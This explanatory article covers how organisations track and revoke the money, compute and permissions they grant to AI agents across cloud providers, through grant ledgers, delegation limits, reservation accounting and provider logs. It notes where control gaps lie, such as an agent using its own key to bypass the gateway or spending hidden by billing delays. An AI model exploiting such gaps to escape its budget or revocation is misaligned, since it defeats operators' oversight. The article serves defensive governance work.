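# Tracking and revoking compute and permissions granted to AI agents across providers

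## What an agent is given, and what taking it back means

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose its own steps towards a goal and carries them out on other systems, for example by renting machines, reading databases, paying for things, or handing parts of the job to other agents. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), define agents by their capacity to decide and act with limited human supervision in pursuit of complex goals. An organisation that uses an agent has to lend it compute and permissions, and eventually wants some of them back because the job is over or the agent has started doing something nobody asked for. Tracking means knowing what an agent holds at a given moment, and revoking means withdrawing it.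 Both get harder when several providers are involved, since each provider's records cover only what the agent holds there.

Ordinary software raises the same problem in a milder form, because a person's click on a button is a fairly clear record of what they authorised. South (2025) points out in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, that an agent may get a forwarded email thread and a one-line instruction, and then has to work out the scope of its own authority. Zhou and Zhang (2026) add in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of the field, that the plan is often incomplete when the user hands over authority, and that two routes to the same goal may need different resources. So nobody can list in advance exactly what the agent will need, and people are constantly tempted to grant it more. NIST has not finished its guidance on the matter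 and is still inviting comments on *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a project page of its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE.

### Four things an agent may hold

A grant is a recorded decision that lets an agent use a permission, a budget or a resource within stated limits. The principal is the person, organisation or agent whose authority the grant rests on. An agent can hold four kinds of things under its grants, and taking them back works quite differently depending on the kind.

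A permission allows a type of operation, such as reading one database or starting machines in one account. Zhou and Zhang note that an agent can have access to a document without the authority to send it anywhere, and can have a tool available without being allowed to use it.

A budget or quota caps an amount, such as dollars, paid calls to a service, or number of machines. *Agent libOS*, a June 2026 preprint that describes a runtime for agents, says that a budget limits how much permitted work may run but does not authorise that work. An agent with $4,000 but no permission to start machines therefore can't start any. If it has permission but no budget of its own, it can still do whatever is free or whatever someone else pays for.

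Running resources are the machines, databases and background jobs that the agent has already started. They cost money for as long as they run, and they may also carry permissions. Amazon Web Services (AWS) can give a machine temporary credentials at launch, and according to AWS's *Temporary security credentials in IAM*, every application on that machine can use them.

A commitment is an obligation to a provider that continues whether or not anyone uses the resource. AWS's *Capacity Blocks for ML* describes a typical one. The customer reserves machines with GPUs, the chips that most AI models run on, up to eight weeks ahead and cannot cancel. AWS charges the whole price up front, so an agent that buys a block may spend the money weeks before the first machine starts. AWS's *Capacity Blocks pricing and billing* explains that the later bill shows used and unused time on separate lines.

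### Credentials, tokens, roles and delegation

A cloud provider checks a credential, which is a key, token or certificate that it accepts as proof of authority, and not the company's internal decision to grant something. The check includes authentication, which establishes who is asking, and authorisation, which determines whether that party may do this particular thing, for this principal, at this time.

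The simplest credential is a long-lived secret key, which works much like a password and keeps working until someone disables it. Access tokens are more limited. They come from OAuth, the standard behind the screens that ask whether an app may see your calendar. The IETF, which publishes the internet's technical standards, describes the exchange in *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (2021), an early draft of OAuth's current version. The owner of the data approves a request, an authorisation server issues a token with a set scope and lifetime, and the app presents the token to the service that holds the data. The app never sees the owner's password. Many of these tokens are bearer tokens, which any party in possession of one can use, as Jones and Hardt (2012) specify in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*. Because a copy works as well as the original, an agent can easily share its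 access with a helper, but it is hard to find every copy later.

Cloud providers add the role, a named set of permissions that belongs to no single person. AWS's *IAM roles* describes two policies for each role: a permissions policy for what the role may do, and a trust policy for who may take it on. Whoever takes on the role receives temporary credentials, which AWS stops accepting after a period of a few minutes to several hours. An agent acting under one role may use it to take on a second if the policies allow, but AWS limits the second session to one hour.

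An agent delegates when it passes part of its authority or budget to another agent. AWS uses "delegation" more broadly, for any grant of access to resources one controls. *Bounded Agents* (2026), an August preprint on the security of delegation chains, describes authority passing from the user to a coordinating agent, then to a sub-agent, then to a tool, with the scope narrowing at each step. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed architecture from the same month, adds that a child agent's permissions may not outlast its parent's, and that its budget may not exceed what the parent has left. For example, a parent that received $4,000 and spent $3,000 can pass on at most $1,000.

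Practice is messier than these designs. South reports that agents often log in as the user, so services cannot tell the two apart. A provider then cannot shut out the agent without also shutting out the user. South also finds that OAuth works well inside one organisation's systems but may fall short when agents cross from one organisation to another or keep working after the user has gone, which is where agents with several providers operate.

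### An example with fixed numbers

In a hypothetical example, a company grants a coordinator agent $10,000. The coordinator gives $4,000 to worker A at provider 1 and $3,000 to worker B at provider 2, and keeps the remaining $3,000.

Worker A has spent $1,500 renting on-demand machines from provider 1 by the hour, with no obligation beyond the hours used. It has also paid $1,200 for 400 nonrefundable GPU-hours at $3 each, and has used 100 of them. Nobody knows whether provider 1 carried out another operation for A, which costs $300. Worker B has spent $800.

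| Holder | Budget received and kept | Known spending | Outcome unknown | Still free to spend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | $3,000 | $0 | $0 | $3,000 |
| Worker A, provider 1 | $4,000 | $2,700 | $300 | $1,000 |
| Worker B, provider 2 | $3,000 | $800 | $0 | $2,200 |
| Total | $10,000 | $3,500 | $300 | $6,200 |

Two more agents, C and D, work at provider 2, and neither has a budget of its own. Both A and B have authorised C, but only A has authorised D. The pattern comes from *VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026), an August preprint on withdrawing single delegations, in which C keeps its authority after A's delegation ends because B's is enough by itself. A spends its money at provider 1, but the authority it has passed on is at provider 2, so provider 1 could close A's account and D's credential would still work.

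The company now wants to withdraw what it gave A.

### Net allocation, and why it is not one number

Most of the original $4,000 grant is gone, so the useful quantity is the net allocation, which is what an agent can still use or cause to be charged at a given moment. It is counted separately for money, capacity and permissions. A's net allocation is as follows.

- **Money:** $1,000 free to spend. If any of the on-demand machines are still running, their charges will eat into it. Another $300 is a quarantined amount, which the company's ledger keeps out of use until someone establishes whether the operation took place.
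- **Capacity:** 300 prepaid GPU-hours.
- **Permissions:** whatever A's credentials allow at provider 1, plus the authority it has passed to C and D at provider 2.

What A can still do differs from what the company can get back, so no single dollar total can show both, whatever price is used for the 300 hours. Counting the hours at the $900 they cost gives a total of $1,900, but provider 1 gives no refunds, so the company cannot recover that $900. Leaving them out gives $1,000, which is accurate as cash but omits a good deal of computing that A can still do.

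Permissions make things worse because sharing does not use them up. If the company gives the same permission to A and to B, both have it in full, and the company can give it to a third agent without taking anything from the first two. AWS designs roles to be shared this way. Money is used up, so the $4,000, the $3,000 and the coordinator's $3,000 must not total more than $10,000. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, October 2026 preprint) shows how a system that checks only permissions can let agents overspend. If one token is copied to two agents, neither can do anything the original did not allow, but both may spend the same last dollar. Rules that stop permissions from growing along a chain of delegation therefore do not protect a budget.

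A purchase also moves value from one column to another. When A bought its GPU-hours, $1,200 left the money column and 400 hours entered the capacity column. Zhu and Wang treat a budget as a vector, a list with one entry per unit, and one budget fits within another only if every entry does. Suppose A had previously bought only the machines and had not yet started the $300 operation. Buying the hours took it from $2,500 and no hours to $1,300 and 400 hours. Neither budget fits within the other, so what A has left can't be given as a single amount without an exchange rate. Their scheme forbids any exchange between units without a separately authorised rule for it. For a company, that means approving a budget of $4,000 should not by itself approve turning it into hours that nobody can sell back.

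Even the vector is too simple for permissions. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, a September preprint by the same pair (Zhu and Wang, 2026), includes two constructed cases that show why. In one, an agent may hold the right to read sensitive data or the right to publish externally, but not both. Each right passes the check alone, and only the combination breaks the rule. In the other, an agent signs up four free workers where the limit is one. Because the workers are free, the budget is unchanged and a spending monitor detects nothing. These cases don't show how often such things happen, but a single case is enough to refute the claim that a numerical balance captures what an agent can do. Tracking permissions requires a list that records whose authority each entry rests on.

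### Three things people mean by "revoke"

*Delegation Rights* (2026), a June preprint on agents that act inside a user's account, says revocation should invalidate active credentials, stop pending automated work, and trigger data deletion where applicable. An organisation can do any one of these without the others. For compute and money, it helps to distinguish between preventing future use, releasing what the agent holds, and restoring the earlier position.

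Preventing future use is revocation in the strict sense, which ends the authority to act from some point on. For A it means no new charges against the $1,000, no further use of the GPU-hours on A's authority, and no more work by D. It does not affect what A did last week. It also takes more than disabling a key. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, a third preprint from that team, imagine a controller that gets a successful reply to its cancellation request, revokes the first token and detects that the local process has exited. Meanwhile, a queue has already accepted a message from the agent, and a remote worker can still act on it. They propose a certificate that the old authority can cause no new protected effect anywhere, but limit it to registered services and to routes that the system controls or at least accounts for. Whatever providers accepted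 before they blocked the old authority still stands.

Releasing what the agent holds is a separate job. The company shuts down the on-demand machines, returns the free $1,000 to the coordinator, and decides who, if anyone, gets the 300 GPU-hours. An agent whose last credential has expired may still have machines running, and the provider will keep billing for them. If the company shuts down the machines but leaves A's permissions and budget in place, A can rent new ones a minute later.

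Reversal means restoring the earlier position by undoing the grant's effects as far as possible. *The Irreversibility Budget*, a September 2026 preprint, builds on an existing division of effects into those that are reversible, those that a further action can compensate for, and those that are irreversible. A refund can return the money without undoing a purchase's other effects. In their preprint on acquired resources, Zhu and Wang describe a purchased credential that still works after the seller refunds the price. Disclosing data is even harder to reverse, because a provider can delete its copy but nobody can make a recipient forget what it has read.

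So the company can end A's authority today, but it cannot recover most of A's grant. It can recover $1,000 at once, and another $300 if provider 1 confirms that the uncertain operation never took place and never will. The remaining $2,700 has been spent. Of that, $1,200 went to a commitment that provider 1 will not reverse, so the company can at most find another use for the 300 hours.

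## Record each grant and keep the balance correct

Before the company can withdraw A's grant, it has to know what it granted and how much is left. It tracks both in a grant ledger, which lists all grants, transfers, uses, returns and revocations. Provider 1's records can't replace the ledger because they don't show that A's $4,000 came out of the coordinator's $10,000.

### What a grant record contains

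With a good record, whoever revokes a grant can see whom to cut off, at which provider, and what should be returned. A's record might look like this.

| Field | What it records | A's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | Whose authority the grant rests on | The company, through the coordinator |
| Holder | Who may use it | Worker A |
| Provider | Where it applies | Provider 1 |
| Scope | Which operations it covers | Renting machines, buying GPU-hours |
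| Unit | What the limit counts | US cents |
| Limit | The most the holder may use | 400,000 |
| Expiry | When unused authority ends | A date set by the company |
| Parent grant | Which grant it came out of | The coordinator's $10,000 |
| Credential identifiers | Which keys, tokens or sessions to disable | The identifier of every credential A has received at provider 1 |
| Terms of return | What comes back, and to whom | Free money to the coordinator; no refund on GPU-hours |

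Most of these fields appear in existing designs. In their preprint on budgets, Zhu and Wang attach a signed certificate to each transfer, listing the original grant, the sender's account, the recipient, the amount in each unit and the expiry date. The certificate also has an identifier that the recipient's ledger accepts only once, so that A doesn't receive $8,000 if the network delivers the message twice. *Agent libOS* adds a limit on the number of uses and a setting that requires a human to approve the operation. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* includes obligations and revocation terms in each delegation, but has no test results.

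Credential identifiers and terms of return are easy to leave out because an agent can work even if they aren't recorded, and the omission causes problems only at revocation. A company that recorded only "A may rent machines" knows what permission to withdraw but not which token to disable. It should record the token's identifier but never the secret itself, since anyone who can read the ledger could then use the token. It should also find out whether GPU-hours are refundable before A buys them.

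The delegations at provider 2 need their own records, two for C and one for D, with no money in them. C needs two because it can lose A's delegation and keep B's.

### Move the budget instead of copying it

Agents can overspend a shared budget if it is stored only as a remaining balance that each agent reads before spending. If $1 remains and two agents read the balance at the same time, both see $1, spend it, and write back a balance of $0. Together they have spent $2, but the error is hard to notice because the final balance looks correct.

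Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, reproduced the mistake with three agents sharing a budget of 60 units, each worth a thousandth of a cent. Every call to the language model cost 23 units. Each agent checked the balance before its call and recorded the cost afterwards, so all three checked while the balance was still 60, and together they spent 69. The agents overspent in all 30 trials, but in none of 30 when Khan made each agent reserve its estimated cost before calling and added a lock, which lets only one agent at a time change the balance. Khan had set the model to give nearly identical answers each time, so the 30 trials amount to one demonstration. The faulty version stayed within budgets of 69 and 100 units, which shows that code like this can pass its tests and fail only when the budget is tight.

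A lock works when all the agents share one balance. But agents at different providers may lose contact with the system that holds that balance, so delegation has to move budget out of the parent's account. When the coordinator gives agent A $4,000, the money leaves the coordinator's account and only A can spend it.

The basic rule for such transfers is that the children's allocations may not add up to more than the parent's:

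$$\sum_i R_i \leq R_{\text{parent}}$$

Zhu and Wang credit the rule to *Agent Contracts*, a 2026 framework by Ye and Tan that applies it to several kinds of resource at once and lets sub-agents return what they don't use. By their account, the framework had no violations in a test with three agents and 50 topics. They also note that its monitor checks between actions, so a single call can exceed the budget before anyone knows how much it used. Khan found no overspending in a comparison that included Agent Contracts, but adds that this depends on the program using the framework's advance check before every call.

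The transfer takes care because the coordinator's ledger and A's may be in different databases that nobody can update at the same instant. In Zhu and Wang's method, the sender removes the money first. Until the recipient accepts, the amount is in transit and neither side may spend it. A shared entry then records "accepted" or "cancelled", and whichever comes first is final. If no answer arrives, the money stays in transit indefinitely.

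Returning money needs the same care, because the same balance can be counted twice. Suppose two branches each report a balance of $500 to a reviewing agent. If both balances refer to the same $500, adding them gives an incorrect total of $1,000. So an agent that works for two others does not own their combined budgets.

### Reserve, dispatch, settle

Moving budget determines who may spend it. Recording spending is harder, because the ledger and the provider can't update their records together either. Zhu and Wang handle each paid operation in three steps, which for A's $300 operation would be as follows.

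1. **Reserve.** The ledger moves $300 from A's available money to a reservation, an amount set aside before the operation starts and equal to the most it could cost. In the same transaction it stores a description of the operation, with an identifier that stays the same through every retry.
2. **Dispatch.** The ledger moves the $300 from reserved to quarantined and saves a signed permit. Only then does the request go out, through a gateway, the checkpoint that allows or refuses an agent's calls. If the gateway has already accepted a request with this identifier, it returns the earlier answer and does not run the operation again.
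3. **Settle.** A signed receipt moves the actual charge to committed and returns any remainder to available. Proof that the operation never took place, and never will, returns all $300. While there is neither, the money stays in quarantine.

If the program sent the request before quarantining the money, a crash between the two steps could leave a real purchase with no entry to cover it. Zhu and Wang therefore quarantine the money first, and accept that a crash then leaves it stuck until someone proves that the request never left.

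Keeping a request's identifier the same stops a provider from carrying out the request twice, but two requests with different identifiers can still spend the same dollar. So each identifier has to be tied to one reservation, one recipient and one maximum charge.

This procedure depends on knowing that maximum, which is often unknown. A machine rented by the hour has no maximum cost until someone decides when it stops. If A's on-demand machines are still running, the company should reserve each further block of hours out of A's $1,000 before the block begins. The maximum can be even harder to determine for language models. Khan's guarantee does not cover reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because providers bill for hidden reasoning that the caller's output limit may not cap. Zhu and Wang exclude any provider that can charge more than the reserved amount.

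Reserving too much is also a problem, because money reserved for one operation is unavailable to the next. Khan's default estimate, based on the length of the request, reserved 6.2 times the actual cost on average, with a median of 2.5. Using the provider's count of the billable text brought the reserved amount close to the actual cost, but added roughly one to two seconds to each call. In a trial of the default estimate with 40 tasks and a five-cent budget, 22 tasks were allowed and 18 were refused, with almost a fifth of the budget left unspent.

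Checking afterwards avoids this waste but doesn't enforce the limit. Khan ran a retry loop, in which an agent keeps repeating a failing step, under five existing controls. Some limit the number of steps, which is a poor measure of cost. The others track spending but receive the price only when a call returns, so they let one call too many through. All five exceeded a two-cent limit in all 30 runs, while Khan's own library, which reserves first, never did. In a separate test with a single agent, a four-line counter using the same estimates did just as well, so the improvement comes from reserving first rather than from the library itself.

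### The conservation equation and the example's entries

Zhu and Wang count budgets in whole units, such as cents, and require every unit to be in exactly one place at any time. This gives the equation that the ledger must satisfy after each entry:

$$\text{available} + \text{in transit} + \text{reserved} + \text{quarantined} + \text{committed} + \text{forfeited} = \text{issued}$$

"Committed" means money spent on a settled charge. The term covers more than continuing obligations to a provider, so the $1,500 for on-demand machines is committed even though the company owes nothing further. "Forfeited" means money that an administrator has given up on resolving. It stays out of use permanently, even if a receipt turns up later, because someone may have relied on the entry by then. The column keeps this loss visible, whereas a rule that only limited spending to the budget would hide it.

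The table lists the entries for the example. It leaves out the columns for amounts in transit, reserved or forfeited, because all three are zero once each line is complete.

| Entry | Available | Quarantined | Committed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company issues the grant to the coordinator | $10,000 | $0 | $0 | $10,000 |
| Coordinator moves $4,000 to A and $3,000 to B | $10,000 | $0 | $0 | $10,000 |
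| A pays $1,500 for on-demand machines | $8,500 | $0 | $1,500 | $10,000 |
| A buys 400 GPU-hours for $1,200 | $7,300 | $0 | $2,700 | $10,000 |
| B spends $800 | $6,500 | $0 | $3,500 | $10,000 |
| A starts the $300 operation and gets no answer | $6,200 | $300 | $3,500 | $10,000 |

The purchase in the fourth line also opens a second account, in GPU-hours. This account starts with 400 hours issued, and after A has used 100, it has 300 available and 100 committed. The equation applies to each account separately. Jobs that use the hours go through the same three steps, with the reservation in hours.

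### A refund that lets three payments through

A ledger can satisfy the equation and still allow overspending. Zhu and Wang show this with an example in which the coordinator has a budget for two payments and allots one each to workers A and B (unrelated to the company's A and B).

B makes its payment. A reserves its own and sends the request, but gets no reply. The controller decides that A has died and refunds A's reserved payment to the parent. B receives the refunded payment and spends it. Then A's slow request goes through. Three payments have now been made from a budget for two, yet the allocations never exceeded the grant and the ledger shows two payments out of two.

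When a request times out, the controller can't tell whether the provider never received it or carried it out but the reply is late. A longer timeout doesn't solve this problem. A refund is safe only if the provider never received the request, so the controller should ask the provider what happened and should not refund the money on the basis of a timeout alone.

With the company's figures, a refund would raise the available money from $6,200 to $6,500. If the agents spent all of it and the uncertain operation then completed, total charges would be $10,300 on a $10,000 grant.

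Zhu and Wang therefore add a second requirement, about what happens outside the ledger. Every real payment must match exactly one operation in the ledger. Settled charges, plus the maximum cost of every operation whose outcome is unknown, must stay within the grant. For the company that is $3,500 plus $300, well inside $10,000. They list four conditions for this and show that a budget of a single unit can fail if any of them is missing:

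- **Each unit has one owner.** Otherwise two branches reserve the same unit, and each makes a valid payment with a valid receipt.
- **Each reservation covers one payment.** Otherwise the provider pays twice on one request while the ledger shows one.
- **The receipt shows the full charge.** Otherwise a payment of one unit comes back with a receipt for zero, and the ledger balances on a false figure.
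- **The gateway blocks old requests before anyone reuses their budget.** Otherwise it accepts a delayed request after the unit has gone to someone else, and both payments go through.

Zhu and Wang proved their results for an abstract model. They also checked the design with two programs that search possible sequences of events and with crash tests on two processes sharing a small database. The budget held in every sequence they tried, and the tests caught a deliberately broken version that refunds on timeout. None of this involved real providers or a production system. The proofs also assume complete mediation, meaning that every relevant action passes through the gateway. An agent with its own provider key can bypass the gateway and spend money that never appears in the ledger.

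How much of the guarantee a company can have depends on the provider. The company can have all of it if the provider refuses outdated requests, recognises repeated ones and answers questions about past ones. If the provider issues receipts but doesn't recognise repeated requests, the company can still keep a ledger that never refunds unsafely, though it may have to forfeit some money permanently. If the only evidence is the agent's own report of its spending, the ledger entries will agree with one another but may differ widely from the bill. A company with several providers may well have a mix of these cases, and should record in its ledger which kind of evidence supports each charge.

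### Spending while cut off from the network

Suppose A loses contact with the coordinator but can still reach provider 1. A can keep spending its own $1,000, since that money belongs to nobody else. It can't safely spend any of the coordinator's $3,000, whatever the balance was when A last saw it. The coordinator may have given the last of that money to B a minute ago, and A couldn't tell. Any rule that lets A spend the money when it is still available would also let A spend it after it has gone to B. Zhu and Wang make the general argument that money not assigned to a particular branch can't remain spendable on both sides of a broken connection without risking overspending.

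So a branch that has to keep working while cut off needs its own share beforehand. This wastes money whenever shares sit idle. If A runs out while B has $2,200 it doesn't need, the coordinator can't move any of it until the connection returns, and A has to stop, possibly for good.

If the coordinator revokes A's grant while A is out of contact, it can't put the $1,000 back into its own account, because it doesn't know whether A has spent it. The share lets A keep working, but the company may lose all of it if A has gone wrong. Small shares with frequent top-ups limit that loss, but they also stop an honest agent sooner when the network fails.

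### What overruns look like in practice

Zhu and Wang's three payments are a constructed example. Khan's catalogue of 63 confirmed incidents between 2023 and 2026 is the most useful source here for reports of real overruns. Khan searched the public issue trackers of 21 agent projects on GitHub, the code-hosting site, for terms such as "budget", "runaway" and "infinite loop". These terms and other criteria produced 167 candidates, of which Khan kept 110: the 63 incidents, 28 gaps that the projects' maintainers acknowledged, 14 requests for budget features and 5 borderline cases.

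Khan also sorted all 110 entries, not just the confirmed incidents, by what went wrong.

| Kind of failure | Entries |
|---|---|
| The agent keeps retrying | 27 |
| Nobody can see the cost properly | 22 |
| The text sent to the model keeps growing | 13 |
| Stored data multiplies | 13 |
| The software has no working overall budget | 12 |
| Several sub-agents spend at once | 11 |
| Settings for the provider disappear without warning | 6 |
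| Images or other media inflate the cost | 6 |

Most losses were modest. One user of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code lost $235 in four days, and the largest reported loss was about $2,150. Khan found no case where anyone fixed a fault before it cost a user money.

The catalogue shows that such overruns recur across independent projects, but not how common they are, because Khan went looking for failures. A second person who sorted the entries agreed closely with Khan on which were incidents and which were requests or acknowledged gaps, but only moderately on the kinds of failure (0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement), so the counts in the table are rough. Khan also looked at 20 projects chosen by popularity and found candidate entries in 12, though nobody double-checked those.

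The mix of entries matters more for ledger design than the exact numbers. Only the 11 entries about several sub-agents involve the race that moving budget prevents. The largest group is agents that keep retrying. A correct balance doesn't prevent retries, but it stops the agent when the money runs out, which limits the damage to the size of the grant. The catalogue has no category for payments that complete after a refund, so it doesn't show how often Zhu and Wang's case occurs. The argument for guarding against it is that the loss can be large when single operations are expensive, such as purchases of computing capacity.

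### When nobody knows what happened

When a reply goes missing, the ledger can charge the maximum, hold the reserved amount or let the reservation expire.

*Agent libOS* charges the maximum when a request may have reached the provider and no better measurement exists. If the system can certify that the request never started, it releases the reservation. It applies every charge to the acting agent and all its ancestors, so one lost reply also reduces what the parents can use. Its counters cover resources such as model calls, text length and computing time, but not money, so a company would have to add that itself. Khan's library charges the whole reservation when a call fails.

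*Pollard* (Syed and Silaghi, 2026) lets reservations expire. It admits an operation only if settled use, all active reservations and the new estimate together stay within the limit. Each reservation is a lease that the running program must keep renewing. If the program disappears, the lease runs out and another worker can use the amount. In Syed and Silaghi's own tests, none of 122 groups whose workers kept their leases exceeded an exact limit. But in two cases they suspended a worker until its lease ran out, and another worker used the freed capacity. The suspended worker then resumed and finished its job, which took the total over the limit. Syed and Silaghi explicitly exclude this kind of late payment from their guarantee.

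*Pollard* also releases a reservation when the wrapped call reports an error. This is sensible if the provider refused the request, but risky if the connection was lost after the provider accepted it. Syed and Silaghi were more cautious with their own money. When they found that a test process had kept running after they interrupted it, they stopped the next run and charged its open reservation at the maximum.

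| Design | What happens to an unknown outcome | A's $300 | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and Wang | Held until evidence arrives or an administrator forfeits it | Stays quarantined | Use of the money, perhaps for good, and staff time to chase evidence |
| *Agent libOS* | Charged at the maximum if nothing better is known | Counts as used | Budget for work that may never have happened |
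| Khan | A failed call loses its reservation | Counts as spent | The same |
| Syed and Silaghi | The reservation expires when the worker stops renewing it | Becomes available again | The limit itself, if the operation completes late |

*Nexus* (2026), a platform described by Nexilume Research, addresses the related problem of whether to retry an action. It fixes the pricing terms when a job begins, checks reported costs against set limits, and pauses automatic retries while it is unclear whether an action took effect. In the developers' test, a log of completed operations reduced repeated writes after a crash from six per task to none, and added just under a second to a normal run. The log can't prevent a repeat if the crash happens after an action but before it is logged, so in that case the receiving service has to recognise the repeat.

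The agents can spend $6,200 today whether the ledger charges the $300 or holds it, but the choice affects what the company can find out next month. If the ledger charges the $300 as an ordinary cost, the entry looks settled and nobody has much reason to check it. If the ledger holds the amount, it stays marked as unresolved, with a name and a date. Letting the amount expire is defensible for soft limits, such as a cap on simultaneous jobs, where a brief excess does little harm and a dead worker would otherwise block everyone else. For money, holding is the better default, with a date by which somebody has to resolve the amount or forfeit it.

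The ledger alone can't show what happened to the $300, because it records only that A sent a request and got no answer. The evidence has to come from provider 1's data.

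## Match the record to the providers' own data

The company can use Provider 1's data to settle what happened to A's $300 only if it can tell A's entries from everyone else's. That depends largely on how the company set A up, because a provider records each charge under the account, role or label in use at the time. AWS and Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, don't add labels to old charges.

### Trace each charge to one agent

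The cleanest method is to give each agent its own account, or its own project in Google Cloud. Everything in it belongs to that agent, including resources that can't be labeled, but the company has more accounts to set up, watch and close. The company can also keep several agents in one account and give each its own role, so the provider's records show which role made each request. Or it can put tags, which are labels such as "agent: worker A", on the resources each agent starts.

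Roles have recently become more useful for this. In April 2026, AWS began to show in customers' cost reports which user or role had called a model through Bedrock, its service for running AI models (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock now supports cost allocation by IAM user and role*, 2026). The feature covers only Bedrock, and customers have to switch it on in their billing export (AWS, *Using IAM principal for cost allocation*). A's calls to a language model would therefore appear under A's role, but its rented machines would not, so they need tags or an account of their own.

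A tag on an AWS role becomes available for billing only after the role has called Bedrock. AWS may then take up to 24 hours to list the tag and another 24 to activate it, and earlier costs stay untagged. A company can avoid this gap by making one cheap Bedrock call from the tagged role two days before work starts. On Azure, resources don't automatically take on the tags of the group they belong to, according to Microsoft's *Understand Cost Management data*. Customers can turn on tag inheritance for cost reports, but some types of resource don't report tags at all.

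Permissions are easier to trace because the provider records each one under the identity that holds it. This doesn't help when two agents share an identity.

### What shared credentials hide

Suppose C and D used the same key at provider 2. The provider would see a single caller, so the company couldn't tell which of them had made a purchase. Disabling the key to stop D, whose authority comes only from A, would also stop C, which may continue under B's authority.

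A gateway can cause the same problem by accident. When agents reach Bedrock through one, the bill lists the gateway's role, so the costs of every agent behind it may appear together, according to AWS's *Track Amazon Bedrock Costs by Caller Identity with IAM Principal-Based Cost Allocation*. The bill may then be useless for checking the budget that the gateway enforces.

The company can give each agent behind the gateway a separate role, or have the gateway open a separate tagged session for each agent. AWS's *IAM principal attribution* explains that session tags appear in the bill but not in the log of model calls, which records the session's name instead. A gateway that uses sessions therefore has to set both the tags and the name. It also can't reuse one agent's session for another, because AWS fixes the tags when the session starts.

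When an agent works under a person's account, the log records its actions under that person's name, even if they were away at the time. South wants agents to use "on-behalf-of" authorisation, which identifies both the agent and the user it acts for. Microsoft and Google now offer versions of this. Microsoft can issue a token with the user as its subject and the agent as the actor, while Google Cloud shows both identities in its logs.

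### Agent identities at Microsoft, Google and Amazon

All three companies sell a way to give an agent its own identity. They differ in what the identity is attached to and who holds the secret that proves it.

| | Microsoft Entra Agent ID | Google Agent Identity | Amazon AgentCore Identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis of the identity | A blueprint shared by all agents of one kind | The resource that hosts the agent | A directory entry, created automatically or by hand |
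| Credentials | The blueprint holds them and obtains tokens for the agent | Each agent has its own certificate, valid for 24 hours | A vault stores them, and the agent uses its identity to reach them |
| Where it works | One tenant, meaning one organisation's directory | Agents on Google's Agent Runtime, Gemini Enterprise and Cloud Run | Agents hosted by AgentCore, plus others that the customer registers |

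Microsoft's design suits a company with many similar agents, because an administrator can disable every agent made from one blueprint in a single step. The company can also name a sponsor for each agent, a person or group who answers for it when something goes wrong. But agents made from the same blueprint depend on its credentials, so anyone who steals those credentials may be able to act as any of the agents.

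Google gives each agent its own identity by default. Google Cloud ties each access token to the agent's certificate, so a stolen token doesn't work elsewhere, as an ordinary bearer token would. The identity depends on the resource that hosts the agent. If the company deletes A and deploys an exact copy, the copy gets a new identifier and none of A's permissions, and the company has to update its ledger.

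Amazon's agent identity extends furthest beyond its own cloud. AWS's *Understanding workload identities* describes one identity that an agent keeps whether it uses an AWS role, an OAuth token or another company's key. Customers can also create these identities for agents they host themselves. An agent may have several identities, such as one for testing and one for production. The Bedrock bill still lists the AWS user or role, so the ledger has to record which user or role goes with which agent identity.

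After an agent is deleted, Google Cloud keeps the agent's permission grants as inactive entries until someone removes them. Microsoft keeps any user account it created for the agent. Nobody can sign in with that account, but the directory doesn't show it as disabled or deleted.

These descriptions come from the vendors' own documentation, not from independent tests. They support South's warning that vendors might each build a proprietary identity system and leave developers to connect them one by one. A company with agents at two providers has to keep its own list of which identities belong to whom.

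### Permission inventory, activity log and billing export

A company can check its ledger against three kinds of provider data, and it needs all of them.

A permission inventory lists what each identity may do now. Microsoft's admin centre, for example, shows each agent's status, owners, sponsors and granted permissions. Such a list is the best evidence of what remains to be withdrawn, but it doesn't show what the agent did with a permission or whether it passed a token to a helper. It can also overstate an agent's reach, since the inactive grants that Google keeps still appear in the customer's policies.

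An activity log records who did what, and when. It includes free actions, such as reading a file, but generally doesn't show what actions cost. The company also has to identify its agents in the log. A Microsoft FAQ says that audit logs don't distinguish agents from other identities by default, but Microsoft's guide to the same logs describes a field called agentType that does. The FAQ adds that the separate log of requests to Microsoft Graph, Microsoft's main programming interface, lists agents as ordinary applications or users, so an investigator has to combine it with the sign-in log.

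Microsoft's guide gives no delivery time for these logs. Before an emergency arises, a company should measure the delay by having an agent make a harmless, easily recognised request and timing how long its log entry takes to appear.

A billing export lists only charges, so it leaves out anything free, and it often lacks detail. AWS breaks charges down by caller into, at most, a daily total for each type of use, so the charge for a single request may not appear separately. By contrast, Google's detailed export gives costs for individual resources, such as one virtual machine, according to Google Cloud's *Understand the Cloud Billing data tables in BigQuery*. Azure's cost data excludes taxes, support charges and credits, so it may not match the invoice even when every agent is accounted for.

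To resolve A's $300 reservation, the company should check provider 1's activity log first. If the log shows that the operation completed, the company can look for the charge and settle the reservation. If the log shows nothing, a charge may still appear on the bill later. For instance, Azure closes a billing period up to 72 hours after it ends, and Microsoft warns that charges can change until the fifth day of the following month. If provider 1 worked like this and billed by calendar month, the company would have to wait until about 5 November before taking a missing charge as evidence that an operation on 7 October hadn't run. Even then, a delayed request could go through unless provider 1 blocked it.

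### What a billing delay hides

The amount that a delay hides is the agent's rate of spending multiplied by the length of the delay. Suppose A runs machines that cost $200 an hour. An eight-hour delay hides

$$\$200 \times 8 = \$1{,}600$$

A has only $1,000 free and uses it up in five hours. By the time the first of those charges appears, A has overspent by $600.

The documented delays are often longer than eight hours.

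| Provider | Documented timing | Hidden at $200 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | Budget figures refresh up to three times a day, usually 8–12 hours apart; Bedrock costs by caller take up to 24 hours | $1,600–$2,400 between refreshes; up to $4,800 by caller |
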